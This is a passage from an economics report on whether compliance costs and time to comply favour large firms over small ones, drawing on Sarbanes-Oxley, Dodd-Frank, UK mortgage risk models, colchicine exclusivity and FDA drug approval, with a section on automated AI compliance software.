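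The timing also makes it hard to blame section 404 alone. The biggest jump in departures came in 2003, before any company had to comply with the section, and the SEC kept postponing the deadline for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Some may have left because they expected the cost. But the share of departing companies that cited the direct costs of being public had already risen from 12 percent in 1998 to 32 percent in 2001, before Congress passed the act. Companies with revenue of $25 million or less also fell from 70 percent of new stock market listings in 1999 to about 46 percent in 2004, but 1999 was the height of the dot-com boom, when investors readily bought shares in young companies.

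The smallest companies have never had to pay for an audit of their controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which mainly tightened financial rules. In 2012 it exempted newly public companies for up to five years, as long as their revenue stays below a limit that is now $1.235 billion. Since 2020 most companies with less than $100 million in revenue have been exempt too, unless their public shares are worth $700 million or more.

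GAO's newer report, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), tracked 98 companies that outgrew these exemptions between 2019 and 2023. The median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. It had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies asked their auditors to start early, and it rose by $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO estimated that companies subject to the audit paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. The sample was too small to represent all public companies.

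For a company with $100 million in revenue, $219,000 is about 0.2 percent. That is a real cost, but far below the 20 percent in the chatbot example, largely because Congress and the SEC have exempted the companies for which F/R would be highest. The $219,000 excludes staff time and software. Representative Ann Wagner, the Republican who requested the study, told a hearing in June 2025 that the requirement can cost a small company more than $1 million a year (Ho, 2025, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). One biotechnology company gave GAO an estimate close to that, with $500,000 in extra audit fees and $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. Wagner's figure seems possible for some companies but well above what is typical.

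Two studies from 2017 that GAO reviewed suggest that newly public companies with lighter duties pay more to raise money, because investors know less about their accounts. An exempt small company may therefore save F but lose part of the saving when it sells shares.

### Community banks after Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank's effect on small banks is harder to determine because the act's many provisions took effect during a slow recovery. Most participants in the debate define a community bank as one with less than $10 billion in assets.

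The figure that critics of the Dodd-Frank Act cite most often comes from *The State and Fate of Community Banking* (Lux and Greene, 2015), a working paper from Harvard's Kennedy School. Community banks' share of American banking assets fell by 6 percent between mid-2006 and mid-2010, and by more than 12 percent in the roughly four years after the act passed. Banks with less than $1 billion in assets lost 19 percent of their share in the later period. Lux and Greene concluded that complex and poorly coordinated regulation was speeding up consolidation. Lux was a senior adviser to the Boston Consulting Group, and the school published the paper without formal review.

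Their comparison depends heavily on its starting point, because the earlier period includes the financial crisis, when large banks lost money and community banks, on average, did not. Lux and Greene also report that community banks' share roughly halved over the two decades before they wrote, or about 3.4 percent a year. A loss of 12 percent in four years is about 3.1 percent a year. By that measure, the years just before 2010 were unusual, and small banks then went back to losing share at their usual pace.

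*The Performance of Community Banks Over Time* (2016), by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, makes a similar objection. The Council was defending a law that Obama had signed, but the history it describes began long before that law. For most of the twentieth century, regulation protected small banks by limiting where large ones could open branches. States loosened these limits in the 1980s and 1990s, and Congress allowed branching across state lines in 1994. The number of banks with less than $100 million in assets fell by 85 percent between 1985 and 2013, while the number with between $100 million and $10 billion rose. Some of the smallest banks left their size class only because they grew. Well over half of those that disappeared merged with other community banks.

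The disappearance of new banks is harder to explain this way. Bordo, Cole and Duca note in *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business* that between 60 and 270 banks opened each year from 1990 to 2008, but hardly any did from 2011 on. A higher F would produce this pattern by raising the size a new bank must reach to break even. The economists Adams and Gramlich instead blame low interest rates, which reduce what a bank earns on each new loan. That lowers m in the break-even formula, which also raises the break-even size. Counting new banks therefore can't separate the two explanations.

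Adams and Gramlich found that established banks also opened fewer new branches, though they had already paid for their compliance departments and would have had to add little to them. This suggests that fixed compliance costs were not the main obstacle, because they should have reduced the number of new branches much less than the number of new banks.

Two economists at the Philadelphia Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, tried to avoid the problem of trends by examining particular rules. They concluded that new mortgage rules had probably affected small banks significantly, despite many exemptions, and that new capital rules might affect their lending on commercial property (Philadelphia Fed, 2016). The cap on debit card fees apparently had not hurt small banks. Fees fell from about 44 cents to 22 cents per transaction at large banks but didn't fall at exempt banks,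 so the fear that had led small banks to ask the Federal Reserve for help had not come true by then. The economists said that reports about the total cost of compliance were largely anecdotal and that measuring the increase would take more time, according to Pachkowski (2016), in *Philly Fed examines cost of Dodd-Frank on small banks*.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), Dahl, Meyer and Neely used a survey in which 469 community banks estimated their 2014 compliance spending. The smallest banks, with less than $100 million in assets, spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7 percent of their noninterest expense (everything a bank spends except interest). Banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion in assets spent $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent.

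Those averages are what one would see if every bank paid a fixed amount of about $110,000 a year (F) plus about 2.7 cents for each dollar of noninterest expense (v). A line can be drawn through any two points, so these rough estimates only illustrate the scale. They do suggest that most of a tiny bank's compliance spending is fixed, while almost all of a larger bank's grows with its size. The economists also checked whether larger banks spent proportionally less because they complied less well, and found no sign of this in supervisors' confidential ratings.

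Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, found that the gap persisted across ten years of the same survey. He did the analysis for the association of state bank regulators, where he is chief economist. Depending on the year, the smallest quarter of banks attributed 11 to 15.5 percent of their personnel costs to compliance, and the largest quarter 5.6 to 9.6 percent. The difference was biggest for consultants. For legal fees it was usually too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because banks pay lawyers by the hour as needed. Only about one bank in ten answered each year, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to estimate high.

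Both surveys cover every regulation a bank must follow, including those older than Dodd-Frank, so they show that small banks bear a heavier burden but not that Dodd-Frank made it much heavier. *The Slow Recovery of Small Business Lending* (Zou, 2018) cites a 2017 survey in which bankers attributed more than a fifth of their compliance costs to the Bank Secrecy Act, an older law against money laundering, and did not mention Dodd-Frank. They said they already had compliance programs in place. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* gives another reason to expect a modest effect. Of the 14 major rules that banking regulators issued under Dodd-Frank, 13 exempted small banks or reduced their costs.

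Studies of banks' accounts disagree about whether the burden rose after the crisis. In 2015 GAO examined staff numbers, expenses and earnings relative to assets and found no increase. The economist Ken Cyree studied banks with less than $5 billion in assets and found that after the act, costs rose by 0.03 percent of assets and profits fell by 0.08 percent of assets. The burden is hard to measure partly because banks' accounts don't separate compliance officers' salaries from loan officers'. Even a little extra work can matter to a tiny bank, since it can't easily hire a fraction of an employee. A Minneapolis Fed model, as summarized by the legal news site JD Supra, estimated that half an extra employee would reduce profitability by 0.14 percentage points at the median bank with less than $50 million in assets, and that two would reduce it by 0.45 points. The model doesn't show how many banks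 had to hire extra staff.

### Small loans

The same arithmetic applies to a single loan. If the paperwork costs $2,000, that is 4 percent of a $50,000 loan and 0.04 percent of a $5 million loan. A rule that adds paperwork could therefore make banks of every size turn away small borrowers.

Bordo and colleagues tested this by tracking business loans of less than $1 million as a share of all business lending at banks with at least $300 million in assets. The share fell by about 9 percentage points after 2010, and they attribute 8 to 9 points of that to the new regulation. They represent Dodd-Frank in their model with a variable equal to 0 before 2010, one half in 2010 and 1 afterward, and they include measures of the business cycle and the crisis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a short account of an earlier version of the paper.

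Such a variable also captures any other lasting change that began around 2010, and the researchers had only about 24 yearly observations. After 2010, small loans grew by 2 percent, adjusted for inflation, while larger loans grew by 82 percent. The share of small loans therefore fell mainly because large companies borrowed so much more, and cheap credit might account for some of that. However, Bordo and colleagues found in surveys of loan officers that banks had tightened their standards for small firms relative to larger ones after the act, which suggests that weak demand was not the only cause. Their data also exclude the smallest banks, where any fixed cost should weigh most.

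Zou, then a doctoral student at Rutgers, found evidence that fits poorly with the fixed-cost explanation. She compared the stock market valuations of banks that made more or fewer small-business loans between 2001 and 2017. After Dodd-Frank, investors assigned lower valuations to banks with more than $50 billion in assets if they held more of these loans. Smaller banks with more of these loans had higher valuations throughout the period. Zou suspects the cause is the annual stress tests, which applied only to the large banks and probably treat small-business loans as risky. If she is right, this part of the reform gave smaller banks an advantage in one of their main lines of business. But she could study only banks with publicly traded shares, and most community banks have none.

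### Evidence from the whole economy

Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards tried to measure the effect in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* by counting restrictions in federal regulations for each industry over nearly five decades. A 10 percent increase in restrictions was associated with about 0.5 percent fewer small firms in the industry and no similar change in the number of large ones. The paper was published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which generally argues for less regulation.

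Counting restrictions gives a requirement to post a sign the same weight as a requirement to rebuild a factory, and the total doesn't show whether small firms are exempt. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, instead used the dollar costs that agencies publish with their rules. He trained software to extract these costs from federal documents between 1970 and 2018, identify which industries had to pay, and estimate the costs that agencies had not published. On average, small firms faced yearly costs of $9,093 per employee, compared with $5,246 for large firms.

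Singla then compared small and large firms in the same state, industry and year. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment at small firms fell by 1.5 percent and at large firms rose by 1.4 percent. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the changes would have happened anyway. He estimates that regulation explains 31 to 37 percent of the rise in market power over the period.

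That last estimate is the least secure because it extends year-to-year comparisons over half a century. Comparing firms within an industry also gives better evidence of the gap between small and large firms than of whether the large ones grew. The costs are the agencies' forecasts, not what firms spent, and they cover environmental, safety and similar rules but not financial regulation. The German Research Foundation helped fund the work, as did a London Business School institute named after Deloitte, a firm that sells audits and compliance advice.

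Singla also read the comments that companies sent to agencies. Large firms opposed new rules on the whole but supported those that would hurt small firms. In his data, small firms faced lower regulatory costs than large ones until about the early 2000s, when the balance reversed. Fixed costs existed before then, so the reversal more likely came from changes in what agencies required and whom they exempted.

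## Who understands the new rule first

Even if two companies pay the same amount to obey a new rule, one can gain by finishing sooner. Suppose a legislature bans the sale of chatbots that lack "reasonable safeguards" for medical questions. Each company must work out what counts as reasonable, change its product, and convince an official or auditor that the change is enough. A company with its own lawyers and a contact at the agency might do all this in 4 weeks. A rival that first has to find a law firm might need 16 weeks.

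If the slower company normally sells $1 million a week, and its customers turn to the faster one while it is off the market, the faster company gains

(16 − 4) weeks × $1 million a week = $12 million

In general, the faster company gains (T₂ − T₁) × W in revenue, where T₁ and T₂ are the weeks the faster and slower companies need and W is the weekly sales at stake. If the faster company keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar as profit, $12 million in extra revenue raises its profit by $3 million.

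The deadline matters as much as the gap. If the law lets companies keep selling their old chatbots for 12 weeks, the slower company is off the market for only 4 weeks and loses $4 million. With a 16-week transition, it loses nothing. Legislators in a hurry after an accident may be less willing to grant a long transition, so haste could increase the faster company's advantage even though it barely changes the cost of an audit. Some customers also never go back. If a tenth of them stay with the faster company for a year after its rival returns, it gains another $5.2 million.

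A small company may adapt to a new rule faster than a large one. A startup with one product may rewrite it in a week, while a large company has to change forty products and get several departments to agree. Large companies are more likely to be better at interpreting the rule and proving compliance, because both depend on experience with regulators.

### Arguments that regulators cannot check

A company has to prove its compliance to an official who may understand less than the company does. After the financial crisis, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) modeled this problem mathematically in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*. They took the phrase from the economist Martin Hellwig, who thought regulators were so impressed by the banks' new methods of measuring risk that they forgot the banks' interests differed from the public's.

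The model has one bank and one regulator. The bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. In the numerical example, half of all banks are good. A good bank has a 20 percent chance of getting into trouble, and a bad one has an 80 percent chance. The regulator wants to tighten the rules for bad banks only, and will leave a bank alone if there is at least a 60 percent chance that it is good.

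Hakenes and Schnabel treat the argument a bank uses to persuade its regulator as a ball drawn from an urn. A green ball is an argument against tighter regulation and a red ball is one for it. A good bank's urn is 80 percent green and a bad bank's is 20 percent. Each draw costs the bank money, but it can put back the balls it dislikes and show the regulator only one. A good bank needs 1.25 draws on average to find a green ball and a bad bank needs 5, so more bad banks give up. A green ball is therefore some evidence that the bank is good, even though the regulator knows the bank chose which ball to show.

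Each ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1. In the example, the bank understands arguments up to 0.7. Half of the regulators understand everything, and the other half understand arguments only up to 0.5. If the bank presents an argument of complexity 0.6, a weaker regulator can see that it is complicated but cannot tell whether it is green or red.

In this model, a weaker regulator who admitted not understanding an argument and asked for a simpler one would decide as well as the expert. But Hakenes and Schnabel assume that a regulator's future salary depends on seeming competent, so the weaker regulator hides the problem and approves the argument. Banks realize that a complicated argument may win approval even when it counts against them, and bad banks, which draw mostly red balls, benefit most. As banks' understanding moves further ahead of the weaker regulator's, the share of good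 banks among those this regulator leaves alone falls from 60 percent toward 50 percent, the share that choosing at random would give.

The result depends on the assumption that the expert regulator accepts only arguments above a minimum complexity, a standard the weaker regulator has to copy to avoid discovery. Hakenes and Schnabel introduce the minimum for convenience in a simpler version of the model, where any equally wide range of arguments would work as well. If experts accepted only the simplest arguments, their weaker colleagues would understand all of them and have nothing to hide. So the model seems to require regulators who treat complexity as a sign of quality. Hellwig's account suggests that bank regulators in the 1990s did so, but regulators elsewhere may not.

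The model also has no competitors, because it includes only one bank. It implies an advantage for large firms only if they are better at producing complicated arguments. That is plausible, since sophisticated comments fared best in the Dodd-Frank rulemakings, but the model itself contains no data.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

The rule Hakenes and Schnabel had in mind requires banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight, so a safe loan needs less capital than a risky one. Under Basel II, an international agreement from 2004 that Britain applied from 2008, a bank could calculate its own risk weights with an internal model if its regulator approved the model. Other banks used the standard approach, a fixed table of weights.

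Britain's six largest mortgage lenders all adopted internal models for setting risk weights in 2008. Nearly all the smaller ones kept the standard table, mostly because a model is expensive to build and run. For a mortgage worth less than half the value of the house, the table gave a risk weight of 35 percent, and the average internal model gave a weight about 30 points lower. Lenders had to hold capital of about 12 percent of the weighted amount on average, so a £200,000 loan of this kind required about £8,400 from a small lender and £1,200 from a large one. For mortgages above 80 percent of the house's value, the gap in weights was less than 15 points.

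Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017), in *Unintended consequences*, used data on 7 million British mortgages to see whether this affected prices. Large banks might charge less for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, so the researchers compared prices for safer and riskier loans within each group of lenders, large and small, which cancels out any advantage that applies to all of a bank's loans. After 2008 the large lenders began to undercut small ones on the safer loans, but prices for the riskier loans stayed close. The estimated advantage was about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points of interest), or roughly £170 a year on an average mortgage. By comparison, only 17 basis points separated the cheapest mortgage from the tenth cheapest in a table of the best offers in November 2016.

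Lenders also specialized. The gap between large and small lenders in the share of their lending that went to safer mortgages changed by 12 percentage points. The reform was intended to match capital to risk, but it moved risky loans toward the banks with the simplest risk management.

Matteo Benetton, an economist who worked on that paper, then estimated how much the two-tier system had helped the largest lenders. In *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure* (2018), he modeled how borrowers choose a mortgage and how lenders set their rates, using more than a million loans from 2015 and 2016. He simulated a sample of the market for first-time buyers under two alternatives.

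| | Actual rules | Every lender uses the standard table | Every lender has an internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of the six largest lenders | 85% | 59% | 74% |
| HHI | about 1,600 | about 1,070 | about 1,310 |
| Average interest rate | 2.72% | 3.22% | 2.58% |
| Borrowers in the sample who take a mortgage | 5,529 | 4,763 | 5,606 |

Both ways of treating lenders equally would make the market less concentrated, but they would affect borrowers differently. Abolishing internal models would take the most business from large banks and roughly double the capital available to absorb losses, but it would also raise interest rates by half a percentage point. Giving small lenders a model would help competition less but make mortgages slightly cheaper. In the final version of the study, Benetton (2021) estimated that the large lenders' advantage raised concentration by about 20 percent,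 the bottom of the draft's 20 to 30 percent range.

These results come from simulations, and first-time buyers may not be typical. The six largest lenders made 85 percent of the mortgages in the sample, compared with about 70 percent of all new mortgages. But one real event supports the link between models and prices. Before a medium-sized lender won approval for an internal model, its risk weight for loans of up to 95 percent of a house's value was slightly higher than its weight for loans of up to 70 percent. Afterward, it was over four times as high. The lender had charged about the same interest rate on both kinds of loan, but soon its rate on the riskier loans was about one and a half times its rate on the safer ones.

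It is less clear that the large lenders understood their risks better. In June 2016 about 1.7 percent of their outstanding mortgages were at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 1.0 percent at newer banks and 0.9 percent at building societies, which are lenders owned by their members. These figures don't adjust for possible differences in who borrowed or when. Benetton also cites Behn and colleagues, who found that banks with internal models understated their risk weights. Hakenes and Schnabel would expect this if regulators approve models they can't fully check, though a regulator could fully understand a model and still be too lenient.

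The large lenders' head start has also lasted for years. In July 2025, seventeen years after they adopted their models, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, was still looking for ways to help medium-sized lenders use them (Bank of England, *Prudential Regulation Authority unveils options to enhance competition in the mortgage market*, 2025). The consultancy PwC wrote in response that earlier changes to the approval process had not led to more approvals for lenders seeking to adopt a model. The authority introduced a new process for applications submitted from January 2026. In a 2026 letter, Sam Woods of the Bank of England still described a simplified model for medium-sized lenders as exploratory.

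### A gout drug and the prize for finishing first

In the mortgage market, nothing legally prevented a small lender from catching up, but American drug regulation gave the first company to comply a period of protection from competitors.

Colchicine, a drug extracted from the autumn crocus, has treated gout for centuries, and companies have sold it as a pill since the 1800s. Because it predated the 1938 law requiring drug makers to seek government approval, several companies sold it without approval. In June 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative to remove such products from the market or make their manufacturers apply for approval. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a review of drug prices and regulation, explains that the first company to meet the FDA's standard could win exclusive rights to sell the drug.

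URL Pharma finished first, after its subsidiary Mutual Pharmaceutical ran a one-week trial with 185 patients. On July 29, 2009, the FDA approved its version of colchicine, Colcrys, for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. The agency approved it for gout attacks the next day and for preventing them on October 16. According to The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists in joint disease, the company received three years of exclusivity for gout and seven for the rare disease. It also sued the other manufacturers. On October 1, 2010, the FDA announced in the Federal Register (2010) that it would act against any unapproved colchicine pills that companies made on or after November 15 or shipped on or after December 30.

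The price rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85, according to a 2010 study by Kesselheim and Solomon, which *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* summarizes. They estimated that the branded version could cost insurance programs up to $50 million more a year. Natalie McCormick of Massachusetts General Hospital led a later study of the price paid by Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes. After adjusting for inflation and rebates, her team found that it rose from 24 cents in 2008 to $4.20, RheumNow reported.

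The law determined most of T₂ − T₁ in the time-to-compliance formula, and the slower companies' own speed hardly mattered. A rival that finished its trial a month after URL Pharma would still have faced years of exclusivity. The advantage also outlasted the three-year exclusivity for gout. Authorized generics, copies sold with the brand owner's permission, came to market at only slightly lower prices, and by 2015 Medicaid was paying $4.66 a pill. Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) reports that Medicaid spent $32.2 million on the drug in 2017 and would have spent $2.1 million at the old prices.

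Patients did get better dosing and safety information in return. The FDA knew of 169 deaths associated with oral colchicine, and half of those that didn't involve an overdose were linked to taking it with clarithromycin, a common antibiotic. The new trial showed that a lower dose worked as well against gout attacks as the usual one, with fewer side effects. The approved label included this dose and warnings about interactions, which the old products' labels generally lacked. This information could have improved every manufacturer's label, but exclusivity tied it to a single product. Kesselheim later concluded that the approval had not been worth it for patients, according to Harvard Medical School.

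Colchicine is also an extreme case. The Rheumatologist reported that the median price increase across the drugs in the initiative was 37 percent within two years of approval, although a quarter of them rose by more than 204 percent. Shortages became more common and lasted longer.

URL Pharma, the company that gained, was much smaller than Takeda, which later bought it. URL Pharma had come forward first, with a small trial. A rule that rewards speed can help a small firm, but in this case it still left the public paying about fifty times as much for an old drug.

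### Software that reads the rules

If large companies are faster because they have more people to read rules and prepare evidence, software that does this work might reduce their lead. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI companies will have to automate compliance because their products change too quickly for people to keep checking them. They describe software in which an "Inspector" compares an AI system with the law and reports each violation, and a "Mechanic" repairs the system, for example by correcting errors in its training data. This repeats until the Inspector finds no violations. Marino and Lane expect this to cut the cost of compliance, remove a barrier to entry and encourage competition.

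How the software affects the head start depends on who has it and which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose the faster company in the chatbot example spends 1 week interpreting the law, 2 weeks changing its product and 1 week proving compliance, while the slower company spends 6, 4 and 6 weeks on the same steps.

| Who uses the software, and for what | Faster company | Slower company | Advantage at $1 million a week |
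|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | $12 million |
| Both, to interpret the law instantly | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | $7 million |
| Both, to interpret the law and prove compliance instantly | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | $2 million |
| Only the faster company, to interpret the law and prove compliance instantly | 2 weeks | 16 weeks | $14 million |

Software that both companies can use removes most of the gap, because the slower one can save much more time. If only the faster company has the software, its lead grows just slightly, because it was already fast. By this arithmetic, automated compliance should help smaller firms as long as they can buy it.

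The software also has to be accurate, and the same error rate can hurt a newcomer more. Suppose an Inspector judges each legal requirement correctly 90 percent of the time. An experienced developer that meets 90 of 100 requirements would receive 82 passes, of which 1 is wrong. A newcomer that meets only 50 would receive 50 passes, of which 5 are wrong. The newcomer has to recheck far more of the results by hand, or risk a penalty for violations the software missed. Marino and Lane treat these false passes as the most serious errors. Their paper is a blueprint that sets goals for such software and proposes a benchmark for testing it, so their claim that it would lower costs and increase competition is still a forecast.

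An Inspector also needs complete and current information about the product. An AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and Marino and Lane say verifying a supplier's information without direct access is an unsolved problem. A developer that trains its own models already has most of the records, while a startup that builds on another company's model has to request them from that company, possibly a competitor, and better software will not speed up the reply.

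Software cannot read rules that officials do not publish, such as those Washington applied to AI models in the summer of 2026. If a published rule is vague, software can list possible interpretations, but a company that can call the regulator will learn first which one the regulator prefers.

Automation could also change what regulators learn from companies. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, arguments carry less information when they are easier to produce, because bad banks can keep searching until they find a favorable one. This holds even for a regulator who understands every argument. If a company could generate a thousand pages of plausible evidence overnight, its evidence would tell regulators less, and weaker regulators would have more material they might pretend to understand. Regulators could use similar software to improve their own understanding, and in the model, those who understand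 as much as the bank have no chance to bluff. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator might run the Inspector as an outside check on the developer. They add that the developer may then withhold some information about its system, so the Inspector could find a violation without identifying exactly what the Mechanic should repair.

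## Approval before sale in medicines

URL Pharma's advantage in colchicine depended on the rule that a drug needs the FDA's approval before sale. Congress built this system in two steps, each after a disaster, and economists have argued for half a century about whom it helped. Some prominent people now want a similar system for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research underlies modern AI, called for one in October 2026, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

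### Two disasters, two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. No law required the company to test the mixture for toxicity before sale. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). A bill to reform drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

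The second law began with hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver, chair of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened in 1959 on companies that charged too much for drugs and exaggerated what they could do. Then thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere to be born with missing or malformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because there was too little evidence that it was safe. But the manufacturer had sent it to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links it to 17 births of deformed infants in the country. Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another such disaster. Both houses passed it unanimously in October 1962.

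The new rules only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster. The 1938 law had already let Kelsey keep the drug off the market, but it reached about 20,000 American patients through unregulated trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA's provisions dealt with trials, but the main new requirement, proof that a drug works, came from Kefauver's older campaign against overpriced and useless medicines. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, a crisis got an existing proposal passed.

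| Step | Under the 1938 law | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in people | The company ran its trials with little supervision | The company sends its plan to the FDA, which can stop or change the trial; patients must give informed consent |
| Evidence | Safety | Safety and effectiveness, from well-controlled studies |
| Decision | The company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency asked for more time | The company cannot sell until the FDA says yes |
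| Advertising | Few limits on claims about effectiveness | Only the effects that the FDA has accepted, with a summary of side effects |

Before the 1962 change in the third row, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing, but afterward the FDA's inaction kept it off the market. Such a delay is a nuisance for a company with fifty products on sale and a serious threat to a company with none.

### How many drugs the law stopped

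In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman tried to estimate what patients had lost because of the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. But the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, so he had to estimate how many would have been introduced without it.

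He assumed that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, N*, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. If N is the number already available, companies close a fraction k of the gap each year:

new drugs in a year = k × (N* − N)

Data from 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about two-thirds, and the model reproduced the fall in new drugs after 1959 without assuming any change in the law. For the years after 1962 it predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Fifteen yearly observations are few for a forecast that runs to the end of the decade, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious under any law. But a comparison with Britain, where companies had the same reason for caution, supports the view that the law reduced introductions. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain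 in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

A fall in the number of new drugs harms nobody if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors about the drugs of the early 1960s, they would have prescribed those drugs less after a few years of experience, while demand for the drugs that passed the new tests would have held up better. He found almost no difference between the two groups. He estimated that one year's new drugs before the law gave patients $43 million in first-year benefits beyond what they paid, with $0.4 million wasted. He concluded that the law cost patients between $330 million and $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

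Critics reply that useless drugs made up part of the fall, and some of Peltzman's own evidence supports this. He used the American Medical Association's drug ratings to count the drugs that the association thought might be ineffective, unproven or no better than something cheaper. He found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962, and 9 among 94 from 1964 to 1970. If those rates held for the whole period, the yearly number of doubtful drugs fell from about 8.3 to 1.5, and the number of others from about 33 to 15. Doubtful drugs would then account for roughly a quarter of the fall, and the rest would be a large loss of useful ones.

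The share was probably higher among the products this calculation omits. Introductions of other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94, and the association was especially critical of combinations. The 1962 law also ordered a review of drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 for safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 such products ineffective.

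The weakest part of Peltzman's study is its assumption that doctors discover a drug's true value within four years. Patients often recover without treatment, so a useless drug can keep a good reputation. His estimate also excludes any gain in safety. His evidence that the law sharply reduced the number of new drugs is strong, but his estimate of the harm to patients is much less certain.

### Small companies, large companies and familiarity

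Peltzman's figures are consistent with fixed compliance costs. He estimated that companies spent $13.4 million on research for each new drug in the years after the law, compared with the $6.9 million he would have expected without it. They also turned to larger markets. The categories that received important new drugs had accounted for an average of 1.8 percent of all prescriptions each, and that average rose to 3.5 percent, as one would expect if a higher fixed cost made drugs for less common conditions unprofitable.

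Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American companies by research spending, using trends in Britain to separate the effect of FDA rules from other changes. Small companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately. They gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research, so they apparently benefited overall. British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so American rules probably reduced British research too, in which case Thomas would have understated the losses.

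Peltzman's data suggest that the extra sales came from prescriptions that older drugs would otherwise have lost to new ones. About 86 percent of a new drug's prescriptions replaced prescriptions for older drugs in the same category. After the law, important new drugs took 0.57 percent of all prescriptions a year after their introduction, down from 1.58 percent. Older drugs therefore kept roughly an additional 0.9 percent of all prescriptions, worth about $45 million in the 1970 market, and this happened again with each new year's missing drugs. Companies with many established products received most of that money, although they also lost sales from drugs they would have introduced themselves.

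None of this requires the FDA to serve the large companies. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modeled a regulator with no bias toward any producer, whose main fear is approving a dangerous drug and damaging its own reputation. The regulator watches the harm in trials build up over time t as

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. It waits until the benefit of approving outweighs both the likely damage and the value of learning more. A company that has filed many applications leaves the regulator with less to learn, so its drugs get through sooner, even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average. The first drug for a disease also moves faster, because patients press hardest when they have no treatment, and well-funded companies often arrive first.

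In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues then tested the idea on real decisions about 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early arrival accounted for up to 70 percent of large companies' advantage in speed. Measures of political influence such as lobbying budgets had no consistent effect. The researchers could not study drugs that small companies never submitted, and they treated rejected applications as still under review because companies often resubmit them. They also cite a 1999 finding by the economist Mary Olson that the advantage had recently disappeared, which suggests that an agency can change how it treats small applicants.

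### Approval as a source of confidence

An approval system might also help small companies by making buyers trust products they have never heard of. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator that can demand experiments and refuse to let a product on the market.

Suppose a drug has worked in 4 of 10 patients, an estimated success rate of 40 percent. The company would sell it now because more tests cost money, but the regulator requires 41 percent, so the company has to treat another patient. If the drug works, the estimate rises to 5 in 11, or 45 percent, and the drug passes. If it fails, the estimate falls to 36 percent, and the company has to test again or give up. A disagreement of only one percentage point therefore produces evidence that patients and doctors can use.

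In the model, buyers who know more about an untried product switch to it from a familiar one sooner if it is better or cheaper. A little-known manufacturer should benefit most, because approval partly substitutes for a reputation. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that Peltzman's cost-benefit method omits this effect.

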